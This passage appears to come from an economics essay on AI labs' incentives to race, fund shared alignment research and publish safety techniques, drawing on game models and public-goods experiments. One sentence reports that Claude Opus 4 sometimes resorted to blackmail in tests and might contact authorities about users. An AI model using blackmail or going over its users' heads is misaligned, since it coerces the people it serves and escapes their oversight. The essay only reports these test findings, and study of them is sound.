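On those numbers the contest seems to account for nearly everything, since removing it closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule. But the result depends on which force Gan removes first. If each lab instead counts all the danger from its own research while the contest continues, the probability falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest accounts only for what is left. The two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger needs three times as much reduction in risk to give up any private gain, including a better chance of the prize. Gan repeats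 the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed:

| Contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose to put half their computing power into research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but gives no independent evidence that it is that strong. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces this result, because impatience and the uncounted danger already push labs to put more than half their computing power into research. Surveys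 of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, but they don't cover a race of this kind, for which Gan expects a higher figure. The contest's exact share is therefore very uncertain, but the conclusion that labs race faster than their joint interest warrants holds in both of Gan's main cases.

The model also suggests that labs would offset part of the benefit of better alignment research by speeding up. When Gan makes safety research 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63% if the labs keep their old speed, but only to 66% once they speed up. If every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times as much as before, the probability is still 54%. It falls to 4% if a common rule also limits their speed.

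Voluntary restraint does not help much either. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals slow only partly, and the probability falls to 57%. Gan draws a similar lesson about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits but sets no penalties and no speed limit. In the model, audits that led to more safety work would lower the risk but would not slow the race.

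In the main version of the model, labs race harder as their number grows. They put 11% of their computing power into research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and the maximum of 95% when there are four. This version assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, each lab may slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

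Gan finds that full openness would stop the race. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, they would share one frontier, and no lab could win the prize by speeding up. Each lab's work would also bring forward the common arrival date and increase the common danger in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh the two exactly as the group would. The labs would therefore slow to the pace of the common rule, at which only 0.06% of computing power goes to capability research, a near-standstill that is a sign of how stylised the model is.

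This result concerns capability findings, which labs guard most closely. Publishing only safety findings does not end the contest. Gan also points out that in practice labs publish with delays and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Even the common rule leaves most of the catastrophe externality uncorrected, because it maximises the labs' joint profit. Gan's "hazard externality" covers only the danger that labs impose on each other. A group of labs might accept a 6% chance of catastrophe because the profits justify it for them, but the public, which bears much of the harm, might not accept that risk.

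### Do labs already bear enough of the risk?

Labs have their own reasons to reduce risk, because a catastrophe would destroy their companies and might kill the people who run them. A sceptic could argue that they therefore need little correction, and this is partly right. In the invented example, $20 million of the funder's $22 million benefit comes from lower risk. Firms also have more to lose than their current assets, since a bankrupt company loses all its future profits. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm that mainly fears being ruined by an accident may take more care than is efficient.

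In the same model, a firm that mainly fears being ruined by low profits takes too little care, even less than you would expect from its limited assets alone. Trout thinks many AI startups are in this position. They spend investors' money quickly, and falling behind a competitor is a more immediate threat to them than a rare disaster.

Whether a lab's own losses are enough to make it pay for safety also depends on the price. In the example, a lab would pay $10 million for a technique that only it used if a catastrophe would cost it $800 billion instead of $500 billion. For it to pay $50 million, its own loss would have to reach $4.8 trillion. The objection therefore holds for cheap precautions but not for expensive ones that are still well worth their cost to the world.

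Gan's model includes nearly all the conditions that the sceptic's objection requires. Every lab loses its entire stake in a catastrophe, no lab expects a rescue, and all of them know the odds. They still race because a lab that slows down bears the losses from the delay alone but shares the extra safety with its rivals.

Personal danger may do little to change this. Executives who would die in a catastrophe have a strong reason to avoid one, but they may be weighing only their own lives, and perhaps their families', out of billions. They may also believe that their rivals would be more careless, and then fear of a catastrophe becomes a reason to hurry. According to Trout, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from advanced AI at 10 to 25% in 2023. Anthropic went on building more capable models. Gan cites Amodei's 2026 essay *We Must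 Pace the Frontier* for the concern that a lab that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival.

The objection also applies to only one of the two failures. A lab that had to pay for all the harm it caused would strongly want a safety technique, but would still prefer that another lab paid to develop it.

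## How the number of labs changes what each one spends

When there are more labs, each lab has more rivals that might pay for alignment research, so it may spend less itself. Total spending might still rise, because more labs are contributing.

### Olson's claim and its critics

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that large groups fall further short of the efficient amount of a shared good than small ones, and may well provide none. Each member of a large group gets only a small part of the benefit from their contribution, and hardly anyone notices if they stop. Olson thought even a generous person would see little point in contributing, and compared one who did to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. He was more hopeful about small groups, where one member may gain enough from the good to provide it alone.

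Only a few labs train the most capable models, and they would soon notice if a competitor closed its safety team, so they are a small group by Olson's standards. The question is how much each lab would spend on alignment research if a few more labs joined them.

Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, disputed Olson's conclusion that as a group grows, the shortfall grows and the amount provided shrinks. The shortfall and the amount provided can both grow, because the efficient amount rises with the number of people who benefit.

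Suppose a new lab pays for $1 million of research that every lab can use. This leaves the existing labs better off, and they will probably cut their own spending. But as long as being better off makes them want at least a little more research, their combined cut will be less than $1 million, and total spending will rise. Olson's argument also undermines itself if it is taken to mean that every lab stops paying, since labs can rely on research funded by others only if somebody still funds it.

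Olson's conclusion is more likely to hold for goods that are partly rival. If eight labs share one team of testers, each gets less of the team's time than if two labs shared it, so each has less reason to pay. With a published training method, one lab's use leaves no less for the others.

### A model with any number of labs

Take *N* identical labs. The knowledge that lab *i* can use, *K*ᵢ, is what it spends itself plus a share β of what every other lab spends:

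$$K_i = s_i + \beta \sum_{j \neq i} s_j$$

The spillover rate β is 0 if labs learn nothing from each other and 1 if they can use everything that the others find. Usable knowledge is worth *B* ln *K* to a lab. The logarithm means that every doubling of knowledge adds the same value, so one more dollar's worth of knowledge brings the lab *B*/*K*, which shrinks as *K* grows. A lab keeps spending until another dollar brings it exactly one dollar, which happens when *K* equals *B*. If every lab spends the same amount *s*, then *K* is *s*(1 + β(*N* − 1)), so each lab spends

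$$s = \frac{B}{1+\beta(N-1)}$$

If the labs acted together, they would also count the benefit of each dollar to the others. A dollar that one lab spends adds one dollar to its own usable knowledge and β dollars to that of each of the other *N* − 1 labs, so it is worth (1 + β(*N* − 1))*B*/*K* to the group. Samuelson's condition sets this equal to one dollar, which gives *s* = *B*, so each lab should spend *B* however many labs there are.

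With *B* at $100 million, spending in millions of dollars is:

| Labs | Each lab, β = 1 | All labs, β = 1 | Each lab, β = 0.5 | All labs, β = 0.5 | Joint optimum, all labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 67 | 133 | 200 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 40 | 160 | 400 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 100 | 22 | 178 | 800 |

When everything spills over, total spending stays at $100 million however many labs there are. Olson is right that the shortfall grows, from $100 million with two labs to $700 million with eight, but only because the optimum rises when the same research benefits more labs.

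When half of each lab's research spills over to the others, total spending rises with the number of labs, but each lab's usable knowledge stays at $100 million. Eight labs together spend $44 million more than two would, because each has to repeat part of what the others have done. Each lab is still better off, since it gets the same knowledge for $22 million instead of $67 million. A shrinking safety budget at one lab is therefore weak evidence that its models are becoming less safe, and a growing budget across the industry is weak evidence that models are becoming safer.

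In the model, a lab's demand for knowledge does not depend on its wealth, so with full spillover (β = 1) the existing labs together cut their spending by exactly as much as a newcomer adds. If richer labs wanted more research, total spending would rise with the number of labs even at full spillover.

The model also holds *B* constant. If new labs instead split a market of fixed size, each has less to protect and *B* falls. With full spillover, if *B* falls from $100 million for two labs to $25 million for eight, total spending falls by the same amount. Olson's bleaker claim then holds, even though the research is nonrival. If each new lab is also a new source of danger, *B* may rise, and total spending rises with it.

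The model also leaves out the race between labs, although a lab that spends money on alignment has less to spend on getting ahead. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more labs shifts some of it towards speed. More labs could then mean less alignment research even if none were free-riding on the others' results.

### When some labs have more at stake

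Real labs differ in wealth and in how much they value safety. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that a small transfer of wealth among contributors to a public good leaves their total contribution unchanged. If investors moved $20 million from one lab to another, the first would spend $20 million less on shared research and the second $20 million more. This holds only if both labs keep contributing and care about the total, not who paid for it. A larger transfer can change which labs contribute, and then the total changes.

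There may be far fewer contributors than labs. Suppose there are four labs, whose values of *B* are $100 million, $80 million, $60 million and $40 million. With full spillover, the first lab spends $100 million and the others spend nothing, because they get more knowledge from it than they would have paid for themselves. With half spillover, the first spends $80 million and the second $40 million. The other two spend nothing, because they get $60 million of usable knowledge free, which is as much as the third lab wants and more than the fourth wants. Adding a fifth lab with a *B* of $50 million would not change the spending in either case. But if its *B* were $150 million, it would become the only contributor under full spillover, and the total would rise to $150 million.

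Adding labs can therefore increase the research done if one of the new labs cares unusually strongly about it. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue that larger groups should act more often when a good costs about the same however many people share it. A larger group has more resources and is more likely to include a few members who are able and motivated to pay. If members differ enough, a larger group may need fewer contributors than a smaller one.

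*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that, in the standard model, the fraction of people who contribute falls to zero as the economy grows. Andreoni saw this as a flaw in the model, because many people give to charity, and concluded that a realistic model must include other motives for giving. A similar objection applies to AI. In the model with full spillover and unequal stakes, a single lab pays for all the alignment research, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published some. Either much of the research does not spill over, or labs get something from doing it themselves that they cannot get from reading a rival's paper.

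One such motive is making up for one's own harm. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads* (Kotchen, 2007) models people who pay for carbon offsets partly to compensate for their own emissions. The average donation does not fall to zero as more people join the economy, because each brings emissions to offset as well as money. A lab that feels responsible for the danger from its own models may likewise keep spending when it would otherwise stop and rely on its rivals' research.

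### A technique that only one lab needs to fund

So far, we have assumed that every extra dollar adds some knowledge. But once one lab has developed and published a particular test or training method, a second lab gains nothing by paying to develop it again. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer called goods of this kind "best-shot" goods. They match Barrett's "single best effort" goods, such as asteroid defence.

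The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) described the problem this creates in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Everyone benefits if at least one person volunteers, but each would prefer that someone else do it. If they all wait, they all lose. Volunteering is the best choice only if nobody else will, so each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

Suppose a technique costs *c* = $10 million and is worth *b* = $22 million to each lab, as in the earlier worked example when four labs adopt it. A lab that pays gains $12 million whatever the others do, while a lab that waits gains $22 million if another lab pays and nothing otherwise. If the labs are identical and cannot agree on who should pay, the natural solution is for each to pay with the same probability, chosen so that paying and waiting have the same expected gain. This probability can represent rivals' uncertainty about what a lab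 will do, rather than a deliberately random choice by the lab.

Write *q* for the chance that a given lab does not pay. Waiting is exactly as good as paying when the chance that none of the other *N* − 1 labs pays is *c*/*b*:

$$q^{N-1} = \frac{c}{b}$$

The chance that nobody at all pays is *q*ᴺ, or

$$P(\text{nobody pays}) = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{N/(N-1)}$$

Each lab's chance of paying falls from 55% when there are two labs to 11% when there are eight. This drop outweighs the increase in possible payers, so the chance that nobody pays rises from 21% with two labs to 35% with four and 41% with eight.

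The labs gain nothing on average by waiting for one another to pay. Each can expect $12 million whatever the number of labs, the same as if it always paid. With two labs, there is also a 30% chance that both fund the technique, which wastes $10 million.

These figures assume that the technique is worth $22 million to each lab however many labs there are. But if each new lab brings its own danger, the technique has more danger to remove. In the worked example, each lab gained $2 million from better products and $5 million for every lab whose models became safer. With *N* labs, each lab gains $(5*N* + 2) million, and the result reverses. New labs could also split a market of fixed size. If the technique is worth $88 million to all the labs together, each lab's benefit shrinks as their number grows.

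| How the benefit to each lab changes | Chance that nobody pays: 2 labs | 4 labs | 8 labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $22m | 21% | 35% | 41% |
| Grows as each lab adds danger ($12m, $22m, $42m) | 69% | 35% | 19% |
| Shrinks as labs split a fixed market ($44m, $22m, $11m) | 5% | 35% | 90% |

Adding a lab affects the formula in two ways. It gives every other lab one more rival that might pay instead, which makes failure more likely, and it may change each lab's benefit. When each lab adds danger, the benefit rises with the number of labs, so the $10 million cost falls from 83% of the benefit with two labs to 24% with eight. A lab that waits then risks losing far more than the $10 million it might save, and this outweighs the temptation to let another lab pay. When labs split a fixed market, both effects make failure more likely, and with nine labs none would pay, because the technique would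 be worth less than $10 million to each.

A higher chance of funding does not make the world safer if the danger grows as well. In the example, each lab that lacks the technique adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a catastrophe. Allowing for the chance that nobody pays for the technique, the remaining expected danger is about 1.4 in 100,000 with two or four labs, and 1.6 in 100,000 with eight. The greater willingness to pay roughly offsets the danger that the technique could have removed from the additional labs' models, but it does not reduce any other danger those labs bring.

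### Who ends up paying?

The volunteer's dilemma also has solutions in which one particular lab always pays for the technique and the others never do. Once every lab expects this, that lab does best by paying and the others do best by waiting. These solutions are more efficient because the technique always gets funded and no two labs pay for it. But when the labs are identical, nothing determines which one should pay.

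Differences in how much labs would gain from a technique can determine which one pays for it. If one lab would gain $40 million from a $10 million technique and the others $8 million each, only the first has any reason to pay, however many small labs join the industry. Olson was hopeful about small groups of this kind. If several labs would gain more than the cost, the one that would gain the most is the obvious one to pay, but the theory also allows for a smaller lab paying instead.

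When labs are unequal, the solution with probabilities implies that the lab with less at stake is more likely to pay. Suppose two labs would gain $40 million and $20 million. The first lab will be undecided about paying only if it thinks its rival is very likely to pay, so the second lab has to pay with a probability of 75%, and the first with a probability of only 50%. It is hard to believe that real companies would behave this way. The rising failure rates in the table are most plausible for similar labs that know little about each other's plans, and much less plausible when one lab obviously has the most to lose.

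Labs may not know which of them has the most at stake or has already started work. If they can wait, each may hold back for a few months in case a rival publishes first, so the research may be delayed rather than never done.

Some people would rather be the one who pays. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put students into groups of two to eight and gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of each group. Any of the others could volunteer to give up a small sum so that the unlucky member received almost as much. They had 30 seconds to decide, and only the first volunteer paid, so anyone who only wanted the unlucky member to get the money should have waited until the last moment. When helping cost $1 and was anonymous, about 22% volunteered as soon as they could. This rose to 36% when the experimenters promised to name the donor. When helping cost $4, the figures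 were 15% and 19%.

A larger group is more likely to include someone who volunteers at once. If 22% of people do so, the chance that at least one does is 39% among two possible volunteers and 82% among seven. At 15%, the chances are 28% and 68%. In experiments with the plain volunteer's dilemma, people tend to volunteer less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups do not reliably fail more often.

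Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that eager volunteers can overcome free-riding unless the task needs wide participation. That exception matters for alignment because every lab has to apply safety techniques to its own models.

### Experiments with groups of 2 to 100

Most experiments on group size use a game in which every contribution benefits the group. In each round, players divide some tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earns its owner one cent, while a token in the group account earns every member a smaller amount, such as 0.3 cents, so a player who cares only about money keeps every token. But in a group of ten, a token in the group account earns three cents in total, so everyone would earn more if all contributed than if none did.

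Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten. When each member earned 0.3 cents per token given, players in groups of four gave 13% of their tokens and those in groups of ten gave 29%. When each member earned 0.75 cents, groups of four gave 50% and groups of ten gave 46%. Isaac and Walker found no statistically reliable effect of group size alone. Larger groups did worse because of a lower return to each member. A token was worth three cents in total to a group of four at 0.75 cents each and to a group of ten at 0.3 cents each, but players gave 50% of their tokens in the smaller group and only 29% in the larger one.

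Ten people is hardly a large group, so Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of up to 100. Paying so many people in cash would have been expensive. Most of the students instead earned up to three extra points on their course grade, and made their ten decisions over several weeks. The average shares of tokens they gave were:

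| Group size | Return of 0.3 cents | Return of 0.75 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 43% |
| 10 | 26% | 44% |
| 40 | 44% | 39% |
| 100 | 40% | 38% |

At the lower return, groups of 40 and 100 gave clearly more than groups of four and ten. At the higher return, group size made no significant difference. Playing for course credit does not seem to explain the result, because three groups of 40 that played for cash gave even more. The averages may understate how willing people in large groups were to give. The computer recorded a contribution of zero for anyone who missed a round, and in the later rounds more than a third of players in groups of 100 were absent.

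Large groups may give more because they have more to gain. If each member has 50 tokens and every token contributed returns 0.3 cents to each member, full cooperation raises each member's earnings from 50 to 60 cents a round in a group of four, and to $15 in a group of 100. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 0.03 cents for groups of 40, full cooperation raised each member's earnings by only 10 cents a round, and giving collapsed over the ten rounds.

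*Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) tested very low returns more thoroughly by linking laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 students could play together for cash. Groups of 100 gave 13% when each member earned 2% of every contribution, and 23% when each earned 4%. Groups of 60 gave slightly less, at 11% and 20%. Groups of eight with a return of 25% gave 27%, not significantly more than the groups of 100 with a return of 4%. Weimann and colleagues suggest that people give more when it is obvious that everyone gains from cooperation, and that how obvious this is depends on both the return and the number of people.

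The evidence is more mixed for groups of two to eight, which are closer in size to the set of leading labs. In an experiment at the University of Nottingham, 364 students played ten rounds in groups that stayed together. At a return of 0.3, groups of eight gave 23% of their tokens and groups of four gave 11%. At a return of 0.75, groups of every size began by giving about three-quarters of their tokens, but giving declined faster in the larger groups. Over the ten rounds, pairs gave 72% and groups of eight gave 49%.

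In *Conditional cooperation and group size* (2023), Li and Noussair found the opposite at a return of 0.7. Their 66 students gave an average of 4.9 tokens out of 20 in pairs, 6.8 in groups of four and 7.2 in groups of eight. Almost half were conditional cooperators, people who give more when others give more, and this share hardly changed with group size. Li and Noussair infer that these people expected others to give more in larger groups.

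After each round, the students in Nottingham saw what the others had done, while Li and Noussair told their players nothing until the end. A larger group may start with more goodwill but find it harder to keep, because each member has less influence over the others and someone is more likely to contribute disappointingly little. Labs watch each other for years, so the Nottingham game resembles their situation more closely. It suggests that cooperation would be easier to keep up among two or three labs than among eight.

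### From students to companies

The experiments are good evidence that larger groups don't always provide less. They also support the idea that what each member gets back matters more than the number of members. For labs, the first question is therefore whether a newcomer shrinks the others' markets or adds to the danger they face, and the second is whether it will free-ride.

The games cannot test the model of *N* labs, however, because a token in them is worth the same to the group no matter how many tokens other players have given. In the model, each lab spends less as the number of labs grows because its rivals' research makes its own next dollar less valuable. The games therefore provide evidence about people's willingness to cooperate, but little about whether a lab would cut its interpretability budget after a competitor published the tools it needed.

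Students also spend only their own tokens, while a lab's managers have to justify spending to investors, who may not get the same pleasure from giving. Labs spend millions of dollars, whereas students who played for cash typically earned about $20. But some labs have founders and staff who took their jobs because they care about safety. The games don't measure which of these influences is stronger.

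Players in these games also do not compete with each other. One student's earnings do not reduce another's, while an AI lab that helps its rivals may lose customers to them. Experimental markets, in which students act as competing firms, are closer in this respect. Two sellers often keep prices high without an agreement, but four or more seldom do. If the comparison holds for AI, an unspoken understanding among three labs that each will do its share of alignment research might not last once there are six.

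## When a lab gains or loses by publishing a safety technique

After developing a safety technique, a lab has to decide whether to publish it. It cannot recover what it spent on the research, so the choice depends only on what publication would change.

### What a lab weighs

Publishing a safety technique protects a lab from its rivals' failures. In the earlier example, where the technique cuts each lab's chance of causing a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, its use by the three rivals is worth $15 million to the lab that developed it. The lab gets no added protection when a rival ignores the paper or already has an equally good technique.

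By publishing, the lab may also give up a commercial lead. A secret technique might win customers who want a more reliable model, or let the lab release a product before its rivals solve the same problem. If nothing else mattered, the lab would publish whenever that lead was worth less than the $15 million.

Publishing also takes staff time that could otherwise go to research. A short internal note may be enough for colleagues, but outsiders need a full explanation, comparisons with other methods and results on models they can use themselves.

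Some results expose a lab to lawsuits or bad press. If a paper describes a flaw in a product, someone harmed by the flaw can use the paper to show that the company knew about it. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests and might contact the authorities about a user who seemed to be doing something seriously wrong. Many news stories treated this as a scandal about Claude, although few other labs had published such detailed tests of their own models.

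But a lab can also get into trouble by staying silent. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments over its late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company had led people to expect that report. Nobody outside a lab expects a paper on a technique they have never heard of, so a lab that withholds one runs little risk of a similar complaint.

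A paper on how users get past a model's safeguards helps anyone who wants to do the same, at least until labs fix the weakness. A published test can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise it.

A lab may recover some of what it loses by publishing if outside researchers find mistakes in the technique or improve it. This feedback is most useful when the lab is unsure whether its technique works. A lab may also publish to attract recruits and customers or to influence future rules.

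### How the threshold moves

Write *N* for the number of labs, *p* for the amount by which the technique cuts each rival's chance of causing a catastrophe, and *L* for what the publishing lab would lose in one. If every rival adopts the technique, then

$$\text{protection from publishing} = (N-1)\,p\,L$$

With *L* at $500 billion, as in the earlier example, the most valuable lead that a lab would give up in order to publish is:

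| Lab's own estimate of *p* | 2 labs | 4 labs | 8 labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.5m | $1.5m | $3.5m |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5m | $15m | $35m |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50m | $150m | $350m |

Nobody can measure *p*, so two labs with the same technique may make opposite choices. Suppose there are four labs and secrecy is worth $20 million. A lab that estimates *p* at 1 in 10,000 would publish, and one that estimates it at 1 in 100,000 would not.

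A lab that is more worried about catastrophe will not always be more open, though. If it thinks its rivals are careless, it has more to gain from their using the technique, but it may also believe that everyone is safer while it stays ahead of them. It may then withhold a technique that makes products better because it fears what its rivals would do with the money from extra sales.

The table also keeps each lab's potential loss at $500 billion, however many labs there are. If the labs instead split a $2 trillion market, each has less to lose as their number grows. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the protection is then $10 million with two labs, $15 million with four and $17.5 million with eight, and it stays below $20 million for any number of labs.

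In a market of fixed size, the value of the lead also changes with the number of labs. Suppose a lab would win a certain share of its rivals' business by keeping the technique secret. The rivals have half the market if there are two equal labs, and seven-eighths if there are eight. The lead and the protection therefore grow in the same proportion, so the number of labs doesn't affect the choice. The lab publishes if *p* is larger than the share of its rivals' business it would win through secrecy.

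In the example, that share is 1 in 100,000, or $15 million of the three rivals' $1.5 trillion. A purely self-interested lab would therefore withhold almost any technique that helped it sell products, unless the technique removed a great deal of danger, but would readily publish techniques with no commercial use.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* claims that governments would give up one second of lead for ten minutes of safety by publishing safety techniques, but gives no evidence for either number. It also predicts that state agencies will refuse to publish unless a law makes them, which is odd if they would lose so little lead. They may be secretive out of habit, or they may think they would lose more than a second.

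With more labs, a rival is also more likely to find the technique soon on its own. This shortens both the lead and the benefit of publishing, since rivals would have become safer anyway, but the paper costs the same to write. Suppose publishing gives a lab protection worth $15 million and gives up a lead worth $9 million, both building up evenly over three years, and the paper costs $500,000 to write. The lab gains $5.5 million by publishing. If its rivals would all have found the technique within two months, the protection is worth about $830,000 and the lead $500,000. The difference of $330,000 is less than the cost of the paper, so the lab doesn't publish, even though it has no wish to keep the work secret.

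Labs will publish less than the rest of the world would like. In the example, the world gains $102 million from each rival that uses the technique, so publishing it to three rivals is worth $306 million. A lead that only moves customers between labs is worth nothing to the world. Yet a lab with a $20 million lead would keep the technique secret, because secrecy would leave it $5 million better off.

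Forcing labs to publish could make some of them stop doing the research. For example, a technique might cost $10 million to develop, cut each user's risk by only 1 in a million, and give the lab a lead worth $12 million if it stays secret. The lab would also gain $2 million from better products and $500,000 from lower risk, for a total of $14.5 million, so it would develop the technique. If it had to publish, it would lose the lead and gain only $1.5 million in extra protection. The technique would then be worth $4 million to the lab, which is less than the development cost, so the lab would not develop it.

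### Evidence from companies' science

Companies in other industries seem to cut back on research that helps their rivals. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) found that companies produce more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it.

Arora and colleagues studied 3,807 US manufacturing firms from 1980 to 2015, along with about 800,000 scientific papers by their staff. When a patent cited one of these papers, they counted it as internal use if the patent belonged to the firm that produced the paper, and as use by a rival if it belonged to another firm. They gave rival use more weight the more the two firms' products overlapped. They compared each firm with itself over time, allowing for changes in its research spending and patents. These details come from the March 2020 manuscript, and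 the published figures may differ slightly.

This comparison could hide harm from rivals' use, because when a field becomes promising, a firm publishes more and its rivals also patent more. Arora and colleagues therefore used changes in research tax credits. A tax credit in a rival's state leads that rival to patent more, and so to cite more papers, for reasons unrelated to the first firm's science. With this correction, a 10% rise in rivals' citations was associated with the firm publishing about 1.5% fewer papers, compared with 0.8% without it.

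For an average firm, which published about 19 papers a year, one more citation by a rival was associated with 0.21 fewer papers, and one more internal citation with 0.33 more. Investors seemed to make a similar trade-off, since about 0.63 of an internal citation offset the fall in a firm's market value associated with one more citation by a rival. The tax-credit correction applies only to the estimates for rivals' use, so those for internal use are less reliable.

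Over the whole period, the number of papers these firms published per dollar of sales fell by about 60%. Rivals' patents became about 350% more likely to cite company science, while firms' citations of their own science rose by about 150%. Arora and colleagues roughly estimate that these two changes together could account for up to 40% of the fall in papers.

These results are mainly about whether firms do research, because Arora and colleagues use papers to measure it. In their data, a firm that kept doing research but stopped publishing would look the same as one that stopped doing research. The results also don't show what happens when rivals' use of a result protects the firm that published it, as might happen with AI labs but not chemical companies. On the other hand, many of the outside firms that cited company science did not sell similar products. The leading AI labs sell similar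 products to the same customers, so a larger share of what they publish probably helps direct competitors.

A firm can learn from a competitor's research, but it may also lose sales to the better products that result. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by measuring how close firms were in technology, based on the fields they patented in, and how close they were in the market, based on the industries they sold in. A maker of phone batteries and a maker of car batteries, for example, may draw on the same chemistry without competing for customers.

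Bloom and colleagues also used changes in federal and state tax credits to separate the effect of research from other factors that help or hurt firms together. The gain in knowledge was larger than the loss of sales, and society's return from research was at least twice that of the firm that paid for it. In a 2007 version of the study, which covers US firms from 1980 to 2001, they also found both effects in three high-tech industries. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* and estimated that society's return from a little more research was about four times the firm's own, up from three.

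Society therefore loses, on average, when a firm hides what it knows. But a firm decides based on its own return, and lost sales count fully against that. The study's method works because many firms work on similar technology but sell in different markets, or the reverse. Leading AI labs work on similar technology and sell in the same markets, so an average across US industry is a poor guide to how much one lab would lose by helping another.

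### Why self-driving car companies withhold crash data

Records of crashes and near-crashes could help every maker of self-driving cars, but companies rarely share more than the law requires. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines why, using interviews conducted in 2023 with 12 people who worked with this kind of data at 12 organisations. Each interview lasted 50 to 90 minutes.

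The interviewees agreed that sharing would be useful, and one described companies' cars collecting the same data over and over around the San Francisco Bay Area. But they worried about what competitors could learn. The events a company chooses to record show how it defines danger, and the format and labels give clues to how it builds its models. The records also show where its cars fail, and may raise awkward questions about who was to blame for a crash. The interviewees were less concerned about privacy laws or a lack of software, which they did not think stood in the way, since companies already blur faces and have tools for handling large amounts of data.

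Interviewees also saw safety knowledge as something their companies compete on. Finding the few dangerous moments in many hours of ordinary driving is expensive, and one company had 600 to 700 people labelling data. Each company tended to think it had some special advantage to protect, although the interviewees admitted that none was ahead in everything. They were more open to improving a shared model without handing over their data.

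AI labs have some of the same reasons for secrecy. A record of a model's misbehavior reveals its weak points and how the lab looks for them, much as crash data does. But a technique is often easier to separate from the product than a dataset is. For example, a lab can explain how to train a monitor without publishing the conversations used to train it.

The commercial motive is also stronger for cars. Passengers can see that a car drives safely, and regulators may keep it off the road if it does not, so a company that solves a safety problem first can reach the market first. As Trout argued, customers do not reliably reward an AI lab for making a catastrophe less likely. A fatal crash may damage trust in the whole car industry, but it does not destroy the other companies, as an AI catastrophe could. Labs should therefore be more willing than car companies to share research on preventing catastrophes,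 but perhaps no more willing to share research on everyday reliability.

Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed 12 people they found through professional contacts, which is too few to represent an industry. The interviews show how some insiders explain the secrecy, but not how much each reason matters.

### What is known of the labs' own practice

Most of what outsiders know about labs' decisions not to publish comes from a few current and former staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its account drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Besides a six-month delay for some papers, the new rules required several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to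 maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com.

The delay applied to papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic. These accounts don't show that it covered alignment research, and DeepMind published its long paper on AI safety in the same month. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse and work that pointed out weaknesses in OpenAI's. If some of those weaknesses affected safety, then DeepMind kept useful safety information from the public because it feared embarrassment or a quarrel, which had little to do with protecting a technical lead.

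The evidence about OpenAI is anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left the company in 2025, wrote that July that much of its safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher has said privately that over several years it became harder to get approval to publish, particularly for a paper that raised a problem without solving it. But a former member of the technical staff remembered that the superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems until OpenAI disbanded it in 2024, was mostly free to publish. These accounts may differ because OpenAI treated policy papers and technical papers differently.

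The evidence about Anthropic's decisions is no stronger, because it comes from employees speaking informally about their own company. In late 2023, a prominent employee said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but added that some work stayed unpublished. More recently, a senior researcher said that staff were generally free to publish and that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

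Anthropic and OpenAI publish some safety research that rivals can use, such as Anthropic's 2026 update to Petri and OpenAI's finding about penalising a model's chain of thought. Outsiders can't tell what fraction of the two labs' safety research is published.

### Hoarding or lack of time?

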